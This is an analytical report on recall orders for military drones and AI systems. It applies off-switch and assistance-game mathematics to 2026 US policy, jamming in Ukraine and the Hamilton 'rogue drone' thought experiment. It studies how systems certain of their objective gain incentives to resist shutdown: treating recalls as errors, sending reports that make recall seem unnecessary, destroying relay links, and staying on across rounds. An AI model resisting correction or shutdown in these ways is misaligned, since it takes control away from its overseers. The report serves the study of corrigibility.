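The memorandum separates a machine's objectives from people's power to correct it. It defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, and "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. National security agencies must make sure that their AI has both, so people would still need to be able to correct a system with a fixed objective.

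Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned in a letter whether the 90-day deadline left enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. In the letter, excerpted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he named geographic limits and the ability to terminate among the existing safeguards and warned against weakening them.

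The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules in its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act, which it finished on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. This would go further than the 2023 directive, which describes the power to intervene as a feature of operator-supervised weapons. A munition that operators can't always reach might not meet these requirements. The rules would bind the department only if the final act included them.

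A dispute between the Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic raised the question of who should set the limits on a system's authority. In March 2026, CNAS described an escalating feud over Anthropic's Claude model. The department wanted the most capable AI without guardrails, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of domestic mass surveillance and of autonomous weapons that would choose whom to kill.

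Three months later the White House opposed letting suppliers hold an off switch. The June memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but it directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The off-switch game assumes that the person with the switch is the one whose preferences count, but when a military system runs on a commercial model, somebody has to decide who that person is.

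The military is also preparing to use many more such systems. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programs together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets a target of October 1, 2027 for initial operating capability. The command needs authorization from Congress, though according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't pass. Its approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly. The published mission statement doesn't cover what those forces may do without asking permission or how to recall them.

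## What happens to the incentive when the objective is certain?

In the off-switch game, a system that is certain of its objective never gains by deferring, and it loses if someone might stop an action it rates as good. How much this matters for a recall order depends on whether the system is certain that it knows what the commander wants, or whether it pursues the recorded mission regardless of what the commander wants now.

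### Two readings of fixed commander's intent

Suppose an officer enters "photograph the bridge" into the reconnaissance drone before launch, and the drone treats the instruction as settled. Engineers could have built that drone in two different ways.

A commander-serving drone has the same payoff as the commander, like the robot in the off-switch game. It believes with probability 1 that she wants what the instruction says. A mission-serving drone's payoff depends only on the photographs, even though the commander gave the instruction because of what she wanted.

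The two drones behave alike until the commander's wishes change. If a ceasefire begins and she now wants no drone over the bridge, the commander-serving drone is wrong about its own payoff. The mission-serving drone is not mistaken, because the flight earns it as many points as before, even if she explains the ceasefire to it in full. The difference lies in how the engineers defined each drone's payoff, so nobody could find it by reading the instruction.

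### A system certain of what the commander wants

In Corollary 1 of "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cover the case where the robot serves a commander. If the robot is certain of the value of U, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational.

This follows directly from the definition of Δ, the value of deferring minus the value of the robot's best choice without the human. Let q be the chance that the human lets the action go ahead. Deferring is then worth qU. Without her, the robot would act if U is positive and switch itself off if U is negative, so:

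If U > 0: Δ = qU − U = −(1 − q)U

If U < 0: Δ = qU − 0 = qU

Neither expression can be positive. The first is zero only if the human always allows a good action (q = 1), and the second only if she always stops a bad one (q = 0). A rational human does both. Equation 4 in the paper differs because the two cases appear to have been swapped in printing. Under the printed formula, Δ could never be negative, and the corollary would not follow.

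Suppose the drone is certain that the flight over the bridge is worth 10 to the commander. If she never makes a mistake, Δ is zero and the drone is indifferent between asking and flying. If she stops 2 percent of good flights, asking is worth 9.8 and Δ is −0.2, so the drone does better by flying without asking.

The drone from the earlier example, which saw a 20 percent chance that a ceasefire had made the flight worth −30, would still do better by deferring to the same commander. Even if she wrongly stopped 2 percent of good flights and wrongly allowed 2 percent of bad ones, deferring would be worth 7.72 to the drone, compared with 2 for flying at once. Deferring would remain the better choice until she was wrong about 43 percent of the time. A system that is unsure of its objective can therefore tolerate many errors by its commander, while one that is certain can tolerate none.

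Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the machine's refusal to defer seems right. A self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should clearly drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing so. It would be irresponsible, they write, for the car to show the toddler "a big red off switch". Corollary 1 also applies to a commander, whose judgment is far better than a toddler's, because once the machine is certain of its objective, any chance of a mistaken stop gives it an incentive not to defer.

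### From doubt to certainty

Theorem 2 of the same paper covers the ground between open doubt and certainty. The robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the human is "noisily rational", which means that she tends to choose correctly but sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action of value U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

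where β (beta) measures how error-prone she is. With β at 0.25, she would wrongly stop an action worth 1 about 1.8 percent of the time, and one worth only 0.1 about 40 percent of the time. The robot's incentive to defer is then

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, which is how quickly her approval becomes more likely as the action gets better. C is the event that she overrides what the robot would have done alone.

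The second term, |μ|P(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's interventions came at random. The first term is what it gains because they don't come at random. That gain is multiplied by the variance σ², so it disappears as the robot becomes certain, and only the second term is left.

μ is 1 in this table, as in the earlier table showing how a rational human affects Δ. This table also includes a human with β = 0.25. The figures were calculated for this report.

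| σ | Δ with a rational human | Δ with an error-prone human (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.0042 | −0.020 |
| 0.25 | 0.0000018 | −0.022 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | −0.018 |

With the error-prone human, Δ changes sign as σ falls from 1 to 0.5, and the robot then prefers to act without her. This happens well before the robot is certain, since at σ = 0.5 it still assigns a 2.3 percent chance to the action being harmful.

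If an operator allows every strike regardless of its value, the slope π′ in the theorem is zero, and so is the first term. The machine then learns nothing from the operator's approval and has no reason to wait for it.

### A system that serves the recorded mission

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues briefly consider a robot that treats the human as an ordinary part of its environment, which is the case relevant to the mission-serving drone. The human's decision is then a chance event, independent of the action's value, U. If she allows the action with probability q, deferring to her is worth qU + (1 − q) × 0, which is less than U whenever U is positive and q is below 1. The robot never does better by deferring than by choosing for itself, and the two can be equal only if q is 0 or 1 or U is 0.

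The formula for q is used in the same way as for the commander-serving drone, but more things now lower q. For a commander-serving drone certain of a good mission, q falls below 1 only because the commander might make a mistake. For a mission-serving drone, every recall lowers q, including the correct ones. A commander who never makes mistakes and recalls 5 percent of flights still reduces the value of a 10-point flight to 9.5. Better commander training or encryption wouldn't change this, because the drone loses as many points from a genuine recall as from a forged one.

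*The Veto Variable* develops this case in general terms. Its agent treats its goal as settled and expects human overrides neither to reveal anything about that goal nor to catch the agent's errors. All else being equal, the agent's expected success falls as human intervention becomes more likely. People intervene for many reasons unrelated to progress toward the goal, such as liability or political pressure, and the agent counts all of these interventions as losses.

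The paper distinguishes an incentive from a "regret". An agent has an incentive to make an override less likely if it can do so without lowering its expected score too much. Otherwise it has only a regret, meaning that the override lowers its expected score and it can't prevent this. A missile on a fixed flight program would have only a regret, even if its software calculated how much a recall would lower its score. A drone that chooses its own routes, reports and radio settings has more options. According to the paper, an agent might remove the people with the switch, influence them or make itself indispensable, so a drone could protect its mission by sending reports that make a recall seem unnecessary.

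The drone in the example could gain at most half a point by avoiding recall, the difference between 10 and 9.5. If every way of avoiding recall would make it lose more than that, it will comply. This is somewhat reassuring for systems that people rarely need to stop. But the gain grows with the chance of a recall, so a mission-serving system has the strongest incentive to resist when its operators are most likely to want to recall it.

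A humane mission doesn't remove the incentive to resist shutdown. A mission-serving drone sent to evacuate wounded soldiers loses the same share of its payoff to a recall as one sent to bomb a bridge. *The Veto Variable* argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare only stops an agent from destroying the people it is meant to benefit. The agent may still have a reason to keep them from using the switch, unless the goal also counts their control over the agent as part of their welfare.

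Designers can change the payoff. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, in which the human sends a shutdown instruction along with her preferences. The instruction works as an emergency stop, and its utility doesn't depend on the task. A machine designed this way can no longer weigh a recall order against the value of photographing a bridge.

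### The drone that turned on its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a story that spread widely in 2023. In it, a mission-serving drone was learning in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles, but the operator sometimes told it not to strike a missile it had found. The drone killed the operator because, as Hamilton put it, it "got its points by killing that threat" (DefenseScoop, *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*). When the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

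None of this happened, even in simulation. An Air Force spokesperson called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", according to Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). The Royal Aeronautical Society added a correction, reproduced in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), in which Hamilton admitted he misspoke and said the thought experiment came from outside the military. He still considered the outcome plausible.

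As a thought experiment, the story matches the arithmetic above. The imaginary drone earns points for destroying missiles, so an order not to strike lowers its score without giving it any information about what the score should be. Removing the operator raises q. The penalty reduces the score for doing that, but the drone can still raise q by destroying the tower. A drone that aimed to serve its commander and had some doubt about its orders would have had a reason to keep the tower standing, because it could have learned from the operator's refusals which missiles to leave alone.

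Destroying the tower helps the drone only if it may fire unless somebody forbids it. If it needed a "yes" before every strike, losing the tower would leave it unable to strike at all. The U.S. Army's manual applies the same rule to human subordinates who announce what they are about to do, and the thought experiment shows what that rule could encourage in a machine whose objective includes only the mission.

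Experts doubted that anything like it would happen. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the review process under Directive 3000.09 would have caught such a system. Scharre said that machines trained by trial and error often surprise people by taking their instructions literally or finding a flaw in the scoring, but rarely by understanding their situation and turning on their controller. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

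Scharre's example makes the killer drone less likely but doesn't remove the worry about recall. The Tetris program didn't need to understand losing to find the pause button. Similarly, a drone could learn in training that flying behind a certain ridge tends to go with a higher score, without representing the operator or the radio link.

### How much error a nearly certain system tolerates

A system that serves a commander would probably be very confident of its objective, but not absolutely certain. A simple model, original to this report, shows how reliable the commander's orders would then have to be for the system to defer.

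Suppose the action gains g with probability p and otherwise loses l. The system receives a signal to continue or stop, and the signal is wrong with probability ε (epsilon), whichever answer is right. The options are worth:

Deferring: p(1 − ε)g − (1 − p)εl

Acting at once: pg − (1 − p)l

Subtracting one from the other shows that deferring beats acting if

ε/(1 − ε) < (1 − p)l/(pg)

The system defers only if the odds that the signal is wrong are lower than the action's expected harm divided by its expected gain. If the possible harm and gain are equally large, this condition reduces to ε < 1 − p, where ε is the signal's error rate and p is the system's confidence that it is right. The signal must then be less likely to be wrong than the system is. A system that is 90 percent confident defers only if the error rate is below 10 percent. At 99 percent confidence the limit is 1 percent, and at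 99.9 percent it is 0.1 percent.

The table shows the highest error rate at which the system will still defer, and what it does above that rate. Designers can raise these limits by making the system give more weight to harm.

| Confidence (p) | Harm equals gain | Harm is 10 times the gain | Harm is 100 times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10%, then acts | 47%, then stays off | 8.3%, then stays off |
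| 99% | 1%, then acts | 9.2%, then acts | 49.7%, then stays off |
| 99.9% | 0.1%, then acts | 1.0%, then acts | 9.1%, then acts |

At 99 percent confidence, making the harm ten times as large as the gain raises the limit from 1 percent to about 9 percent. That is almost the same limit as for a system with 90 percent confidence and equal stakes, so weighting harm heavily can have much the same effect as doubt. A weapon with near-total confidence in its target would still have a strong incentive to wait for an answer if its objective penalized a wrongful strike severely enough.

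Engineers can give a large negative score to a harm such as hitting a hospital, but if the expected harm far outweighs the expected gain, the system will stay at base rather than risk a mistaken permission. They also can't score an event that nobody foresaw, and unforeseen events are one of the main reasons for having a recall order.

### Forged, garbled and mistaken orders

In a military system, ε has to cover everything that could go wrong between what the commander wants and what the receiver registers. The commander may misjudge the situation, the transmission may arrive garbled, or an enemy may forge a recall.

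Neth gives similar reasons why a household robot might distrust a person's answer. The robot may mishear "yes" as "no". The person may also be lying, deceiving herself, or giving a false answer for strategic reasons. Neth thinks building robots that ignore these possibilities wouldn't help much, because a robot without an accurate picture of human psychology would do badly at many real tasks.

Neth illustrates the effect with a second version of the hotel example. Rob, the AI assistant, now believes the expensive hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right, so Rob gains at most 0.5 by asking. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time, Rob does better by booking at once. The two-outcome formula gives the same threshold.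 Rob is 90 percent confident that the hotel is worth booking, the average gain is 45 and the average loss is 5, so the right side of the condition is (0.1 × 5)/(0.9 × 45), or 0.0123.

Neth shows that one can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident, so such a low threshold does not depend on an odd example.

At an error rate of 2 percent, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said. The same thing could happen with a recall. Suppose a drone is 99 percent confident in its mission, with equal stakes, and knows that the signal is wrong 2 percent of the time. A recall arrives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the mission is still good is

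(0.99 × 0.02)/(0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) = 0.67

So the drone calculates that the recall is more likely to be an error than a correction. It could log the order correctly and fly on, without disabling its receiver or using a mountain to block the signal. The same arithmetic applies to a fairly accurate test for a rare disease, where most positive results are false alarms.

Forgery makes the problem worse because ε then depends partly on the enemy. An enemy who learns that a type of drone obeys recall orders has a reason to forge them. If the designers respond by programming the drone to expect frequent forgeries, they also give it a reason to ignore real orders. Authentication lets the drone check who sent an order, which lowers ε and so helps a commander-serving system obey.

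The two kinds of error are not equally damaging. Wängberg and colleagues allow for any pattern of human error and find that the best move depends on just five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. Acting at once beats deferring if

P(good) × P(she stops it, if good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she stops it, if bad) × average harm

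This condition follows from the expected-value calculation in their proof, but their main theorem and its corollary, as printed, contain some mixed-up symbols. The two-outcome model above is the special case in which both kinds of error are equally likely.

The 99-percent-confident drone with equal stakes will defer to a commander who never stops a good mission, even one who fails to stop half of the bad ones, because the left side of the condition is zero. It will not defer to a commander who catches every bad mission but wrongly stops 2 percent of the good ones, since 0.99 × 0.02 is larger than 0.01 × 1. A confident system's incentive to bypass its commander comes from false recalls. A commander who recalls the drone at the slightest doubt may sound safer, but makes more of them.

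To keep their analysis within game theory, Wängberg and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes as a perfectly rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. This is a strange way to model an honest mistake, but it describes an enemy with a forged recall order fairly well.

### Systems that don't represent doubt

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that this picture of human error is artificial and that the robot in Wängberg's version never learns what the human prefers. In their version, the human first sends the robot a set of choices between pairs of options. In their running example, she says which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from these choices and then decides whether to act on a new recipe, do nothing, or defer to her.

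She is boundedly rational, which here means that random noise affects her choices. The results fall into four cases:

| | Robot uncertain of her preferences | Robot certain of her preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is never worse than the alternatives |
| Boundedly rational human | Deferring is optimal if the robot's uncertainty is large enough compared with her errors | Deferring is never optimal |

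A robot must therefore be uncertain of its objective to defer to a boundedly rational human, though uncertainty alone isn't enough. Adding a penalty for communication removes even the tie in the top right cell, so a robot that is certain of its objective never defers to anyone. Waiting for a commander nearly always has some downside, so the tie would rarely hold in practice.

The result is less harsh under a different model of human error. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who can't tell two options apart when their values are close, but chooses correctly whenever the difference is large enough. A robot that is certain of its objective loses by deferring to her on the close calls, but does as well by deferring as by any other choice on the rest. So if commanders make mistakes only when little is at stake, even a system that is certain of its objective gains nothing by bypassing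 them on the decisions that matter most. But commanders who have to decide under fire with poor information may also make mistakes when much is at stake.

The authors then tested four ways of estimating the human's preferences in 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy choices. Three of the methods tracked how uncertain the estimate was, and robots using them sometimes deferred. The fourth produced only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and robots using it never deferred.

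The robots in the last group were certain because they had no way to represent that their estimate of the human's tastes was only a best guess from 30 noisy choices. Benavoli and colleagues point out that their conclusions about a robot without uncertainty hold whether or not the robot is correct. Engineers could therefore unintentionally build a weapon that is certain of the commander's intent by storing that intent as a single set of numbers.

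### Is it wrong to override a mistaken commander?

In the commander-serving case, the machine bypasses the commander for her benefit, although bypassing her has looked like a failure so far. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot that sometimes disobeys can serve a person better than one that always obeys. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

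"Should Robots Be Obedient?" models a human who gives an order at every step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. The robot treats her orders as evidence of what she wants and picks the action that is best according to its current estimate. The paper proves that the optimal robot does at least as well for her as one that obeys blindly, and that it obeys every order if and only if she is rational. A robot that blindly obeys a fallible person therefore forgoes the good it could have done by correcting her mistakes.

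In simulations, this advantage grew as the robot learned, and the robot obeyed less often until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. When the human was more erratic, the robot could eventually gain more by disobeying, but it learned more slowly from her orders.

All of this depends on the robot having a correct model of what the human might want. When Milli and colleagues removed from the robot's model some of the features that mattered to the human, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and did much less damage. If no setting of the robot's model could make an order sensible, the robot would refuse the order even the first time the human gave it. A drone whose model covers targets, fuel and weather, but not ceasefires, could refuse a recall order for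 this reason.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" proposes a partial safeguard. The robot obeys blindly for the first few orders, ten in the paper's test, and checks how often its own estimate would have led it to follow a first order. With a sound model and a suitable way of estimating, it should nearly always have obeyed. If it often would have refused, its model probably lacks some feature that matters to the human, and it should keep obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. The paper's long-term goal is robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but until then it recommends erring on the side of obedience.

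Neth accepts that a robot can rationally override a person who may be mistaken, and that this can look fine to an outside observer if the robot's prior belief is reasonable. The same reasoning can look terrible if the prior is strange. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The robot is quite confident that people would approve and slightly doubts that it would understand their answer correctly, so it goes ahead without asking.

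The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to state human preferences correctly, since the robot would defer wherever the designers had made a mistake. But if signals can mislead the robot, whether it defers depends on its prior, and Neth suspects that a correct prior is as hard to specify as a correct objective. I think Neth has the stronger side of the argument about recall, because people most need a recall order when they have put something wrong into the system.

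A drone that is completely certain of its preloaded mission has the most extreme possible prior, a probability of 1. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can lower that probability. Even if the commander sends a hundred correct, properly authenticated recall orders, the drone will treat every one as a mistake.

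## What if waiting for the commander costs time, or the link is down?

A machine that shares its commander's payoff will wait for her answer only while waiting would do less damage than the harm she might prevent. The more confident the machine is, the lower its estimate of that harm, so even a short delay or a slightly unreliable radio can make it go ahead without her. If no message can reach it, it follows the fallback its designers loaded.

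The original off-switch game has one round and no penalty for asking. Garber and colleagues keep both assumptions in their version, but say that a game with many rounds would be especially interesting to study because it may create new incentives to avoid shutdown.

### How much delay a confident system accepts

The two-outcome model from the previous section can include the cost of waiting. The extensions here are this reference's own. As before, an action gains g with probability p and otherwise loses l. The commander now never errs, but waiting for her costs c whatever she answers. The options are worth:

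Waiting: pg − c

Acting at once: pg − (1 − p)l

If the machine would act when it couldn't ask the commander, waiting for her is better only if c is below (1 − p)l, the expected harm from acting without her. The drone over the bridge estimated a 20 percent chance that a ceasefire had made its flight worth −30, so its limit for c is 0.2 × 30 = 6, more than half the value of its photographs. For a drone that is 99 percent confident, with 10 points at stake either way, the limit is only 0.1.

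In practice, c might be fuel, extra minutes within range of air defenses, or the chance that a target drives away. Some actions also finish before anybody can review them. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, argues that a system that acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can intervene has effectively acted without authority. Such a system has to pause to give the commander a real decision, and pausing incurs c.

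Delays and lost links cause more trouble when a system has to ask for permission than when it only has to listen for a recall order. A drone that flies its mission with the receiver on only has to stay reachable, perhaps by flying a little higher than it otherwise would.

### When an answer may never come

Now suppose that asking is free but the link works only with probability q, and that the drone must abandon the mission if it hears nothing. Waiting is then worth qpg, because the drone gets the gain only if the mission is good and the commander's approval arrives. It beats acting at once only if

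q ≥ (pg − (1 − p)l)/(pg)

The table gives the limits for a commander who never makes mistakes. The second column assumes a working link, and the last two assume that asking has no other drawback.

| Confidence (p) | Highest acceptable cost of waiting, as a share of the gain (harm equals gain) | Lowest acceptable link reliability (harm equals gain) | Lowest acceptable link reliability (harm is 10 times the gain) |
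|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 89% | Any |
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% |

"Any" marks the cases where the system would stay off if it couldn't ask, so even a bad link can only help. The bridge drone, which is 80 percent confident and gives heavy weight to avoiding a serious mistake, would wait for a link that worked one time in four.

Even when the link works 95 percent of the time, a drone that is 99 percent confident goes ahead, while one that is 90 percent confident waits. The more confident the drone is, the more reliable the link must be for it to wait, and jamming makes the link less reliable. High confidence and jamming tend to occur together, because designers who expect jamming are the most likely to settle the mission before launch.

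The result changes if silence means "carry on". Waiting is then worth pg − (1 − q)(1 − p)l, which is never less than the value of acting at once, so a commander-serving drone has no reason to stop listening, however bad the link is. But if the link fails, the drone will carry out even a mission the commander would have stopped.

### A hundred rounds instead of one

Garber and colleagues cite Freedman and Gleave (2022) on repeated play. Freedman and Gleave changed the game's assumptions one at a time to see whether the robot would still accept shutdown. Their robot can take either of two actions, or skip a round without shutting down. The human can tell it to shut down but can't force it to, so the robot chooses whether to comply.

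The game lasts 100 rounds. In the first round, the robot proposes one of its two actions and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action would be worse than nothing. In a one-round game it would then switch itself off, since it would have nothing left to gain. But with 99 rounds to go, the other action might still be a good one, and the robot can find out only if it keeps running. So it does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next.

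This can happen even when the second action is unlikely to be worthwhile. Suppose it has only a 10 percent chance of being worth 1 point per round, and the human would veto it otherwise. Shutting down is worth zero, while staying on is worth 0.1 × 99 = 9.9.

Freedman and Gleave propose fixing this with a third reply, "wait", which rejects the action without ending the game. If the human says "shut down" when she could have said "wait", a robot that trusts her judgment can infer that none of its other ideas are worth hearing, so it has no reason to stay on. The military equivalent would be separate orders for "leave the bridge alone" and "come home". Without them, a drone with a list of tasks might interpret a recall as rejecting only the first task and move on to the second.

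A plan that runs over many rounds is also harder for the human to judge than a single step, and Freedman and Gleave suppose that she might wrongly stop one good plan in ten. Asking her about each small step would make her answers more accurate, but the number of questions then grows with the number of rounds. If a drone lost 0.05 points for each question and asked one every minute of a six-hour patrol, it would lose 18 points on a mission worth 10. Freedman and Gleave's own example is a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug. The best robot in their analysis therefore sometimes takes a doubtful action without asking, although it still shuts down if the human explicitly tells it to.

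*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives each question a small penalty and lets software learn when to ask. At every step, an AI either acts or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change or stop an action only if the AI has asked. In one test, the researchers trained an AI to cross a grid and then put lava on its route. The penalty was 50 points for entering lava and 0.1 for each question and each act of oversight. Looking at one step alone, a question answered by oversight is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of entering lava by more than 0.4 percentage points. At first, the AI asked about half the time and the human oversaw about half the time. Both rates settled at 28 percent, and the AI stopped entering lava.

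Overman and Bayati also tested 144 software tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with language models playing both the AI and the human. Asking at the risky steps worked better than always asking or never asking. They prove that if the AI and the human share a payoff, any switch from asking to acting that benefits the AI can't hurt the human. On this account, a machine does what its commander would want when it skips a question because the delay would do more damage than the answer could prevent.

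That reassurance depends on the machine having the right payoff and the right probabilities. A reader made much the same objection in the discussion after Freedman and Gleave's analysis. The reader argued that a robot can cope with an error-prone human if it knows exactly how she errs, but that misspecification is a serious problem, meaning the robot has the wrong model of her or the wrong prior belief about her values. Freedman agreed that a wrong model of the human is a severe problem.

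The objection looks right. In the two-outcome model, suppose a drone is 99 percent confident that the commander wants the mission, with 10 points at stake either way and a 95 percent reliable link. If its confidence is justified, going ahead is worth 9.8 and waiting about 9.4, so going ahead serves the commander better. If the true chance that she wants the mission is only 70 percent, going ahead is worth 4 and waiting 6.65, but the drone still calculates with 99 percent and goes ahead. Going ahead without her answer is a mistake only when the drone's confidence is wrong.

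Freedman and Gleave thought the failures they found were often mild. Their disobedient robots typically paused, looked for more information or became more cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had just rejected. They suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. The reader doubted that assistance games deserved this credit, and Freedman answered that the claim covered only some of the behaviors in the examples, not assistance games in general.

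A kitchen robot can pause harmlessly, but an armed drone that has been told to leave could break a ceasefire by staying overhead in case the commander has another task for it. A mission-serving drone would fail more seriously, because the rejected action is still the one its objective rewards.

### A missing recall and a late one

A drone behind a mountain or under complete jamming can't receive a recall, so it has no order to resist and follows its fallback. If that fallback is to continue, the drone's continued flight isn't evidence that it would have disobeyed a recall. The off-switch game's incentive to accept shutdown doesn't affect what the drone does until contact becomes possible again.

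Failures during a lost link are easy to mistake for defiance. On August 2, 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes after takeoff. It was supposed to return to base, but according to FlightGlobal, it flew 32 kilometers in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around Washington, and the operator regained control only after switching to another ground station. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported that the helicopter was about 40 miles from the capital. Engadget joked about the episode in *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010). The Navy found a software fault, and nothing in its account suggests that the helicopter was weighing its mission against an order.

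The incentive matters when a recall might arrive if the system stays reachable. A drone could climb above a ridge to listen for a minute, or pause at the edge of a jammed area before going in. If its fallback is to continue, listening is worth q(1 − p)l to a commander-serving drone, where q is now the chance of making contact. At 99 percent confidence, with 10 points of possible harm and an even chance of contact, it would give up to 0.05 points to listen. If half the harm would be done before contact, it would give up half as much. A mission-serving drone would give up nothing to listen and might give up something to avoid listening. The two could look the same from the ground, since either might fly low behind a ridge to avoid being shot down.

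When a recall arrives, any loss from waiting for it has already happened, but a system that weighs orders still has to judge whether the recall is genuine and correct, and the timing affects that judgment. Suppose a flight is worth 10 points if the commander wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and both figures include a loss of 4 points for the fuel and risk of flying out. Once the drone is over the bridge, those 4 points are lost whatever it does next, so carrying on adds 14 points if she wants the photographs and subtracts only 6 if she doesn't. If the drone was 90 percent confident before the recall that she wanted the flight, the highest error rate at which it would obey falls from 10 percent at launch to about 4.5 percent over the bridge. The same order, over an equally reliable channel, could therefore turn the drone back early in the flight but not near the end.

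### Jamming and the cost of each fallback

In Ukraine, the link's reliability depends heavily on the enemy. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, describe how jammers shrank during 2023 from systems weighing several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms. Drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, appeared in 2024. Russian versions usually reach 10 to 25 kilometers, though the cable makes them heavier, slower and harder to control. As long as the cable holds, the operator can call off the attack, whatever assumptions about the objective are built into the drone's software.

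Other developers have made the link less necessary. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. Part of the gain comes from relying less on the pilot's skill, so the figures don't measure the effect of the link alone. But they show why few commanders would accept a drone that abandons its mission whenever the signal drops. By August 2026, Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can finish a mission after jamming has cut them off, according to the Ukrainian news report *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, 2026).

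Kostiuk and colleagues say that people in this war still make the decisions to kill, while software mostly helps with tasks such as steering a drone through the last stretch to its target. CSIS adds that operators can override the autonomous functions. But once the radio link is lost, an operator can't withdraw approval for a target.

If a machine stops whenever it loses contact with its commander, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link. GAO's *Counter-Drone Technologies*, a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, explains that breaking a drone's link can make it land or fly back to its operator, and cites a finding that jamming is the most common way to counter drones. The enemy doesn't need to forge an order, so authenticating orders is no protection. Silence also carries little information about what the commander wants, so the argument for deferring gives a machine no reason to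 stop because of it. Designers who want the machine to stop when the link is lost have to build that in as a rule.

*Each fallback is expensive in a different situation:*

| Fallback on silence | If the commander still wants the mission | If she no longer wants it | What jamming achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The mission is lost | The harm is avoided | Sends the drone home |
| Loiter | Fuel, time and exposure to attack | The drone stays in the area but can still receive a recall | Holds the drone until its fuel or time runs out |
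| Continue | Nothing is lost | The harm goes ahead | Blocks the recall |

In peacetime, what an uncrewed aircraft does when its link fails may make little difference. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively had 12 retired air traffic controllers handle busy simulated airspace near Los Angeles that included one uncrewed aircraft. When its link failed, the aircraft turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or kept to its programmed course. Its response had no significant effect on safety, efficiency or the controllers' workload, although the sample was small. The simulation did not include jamming or an attempt to call off an attack.

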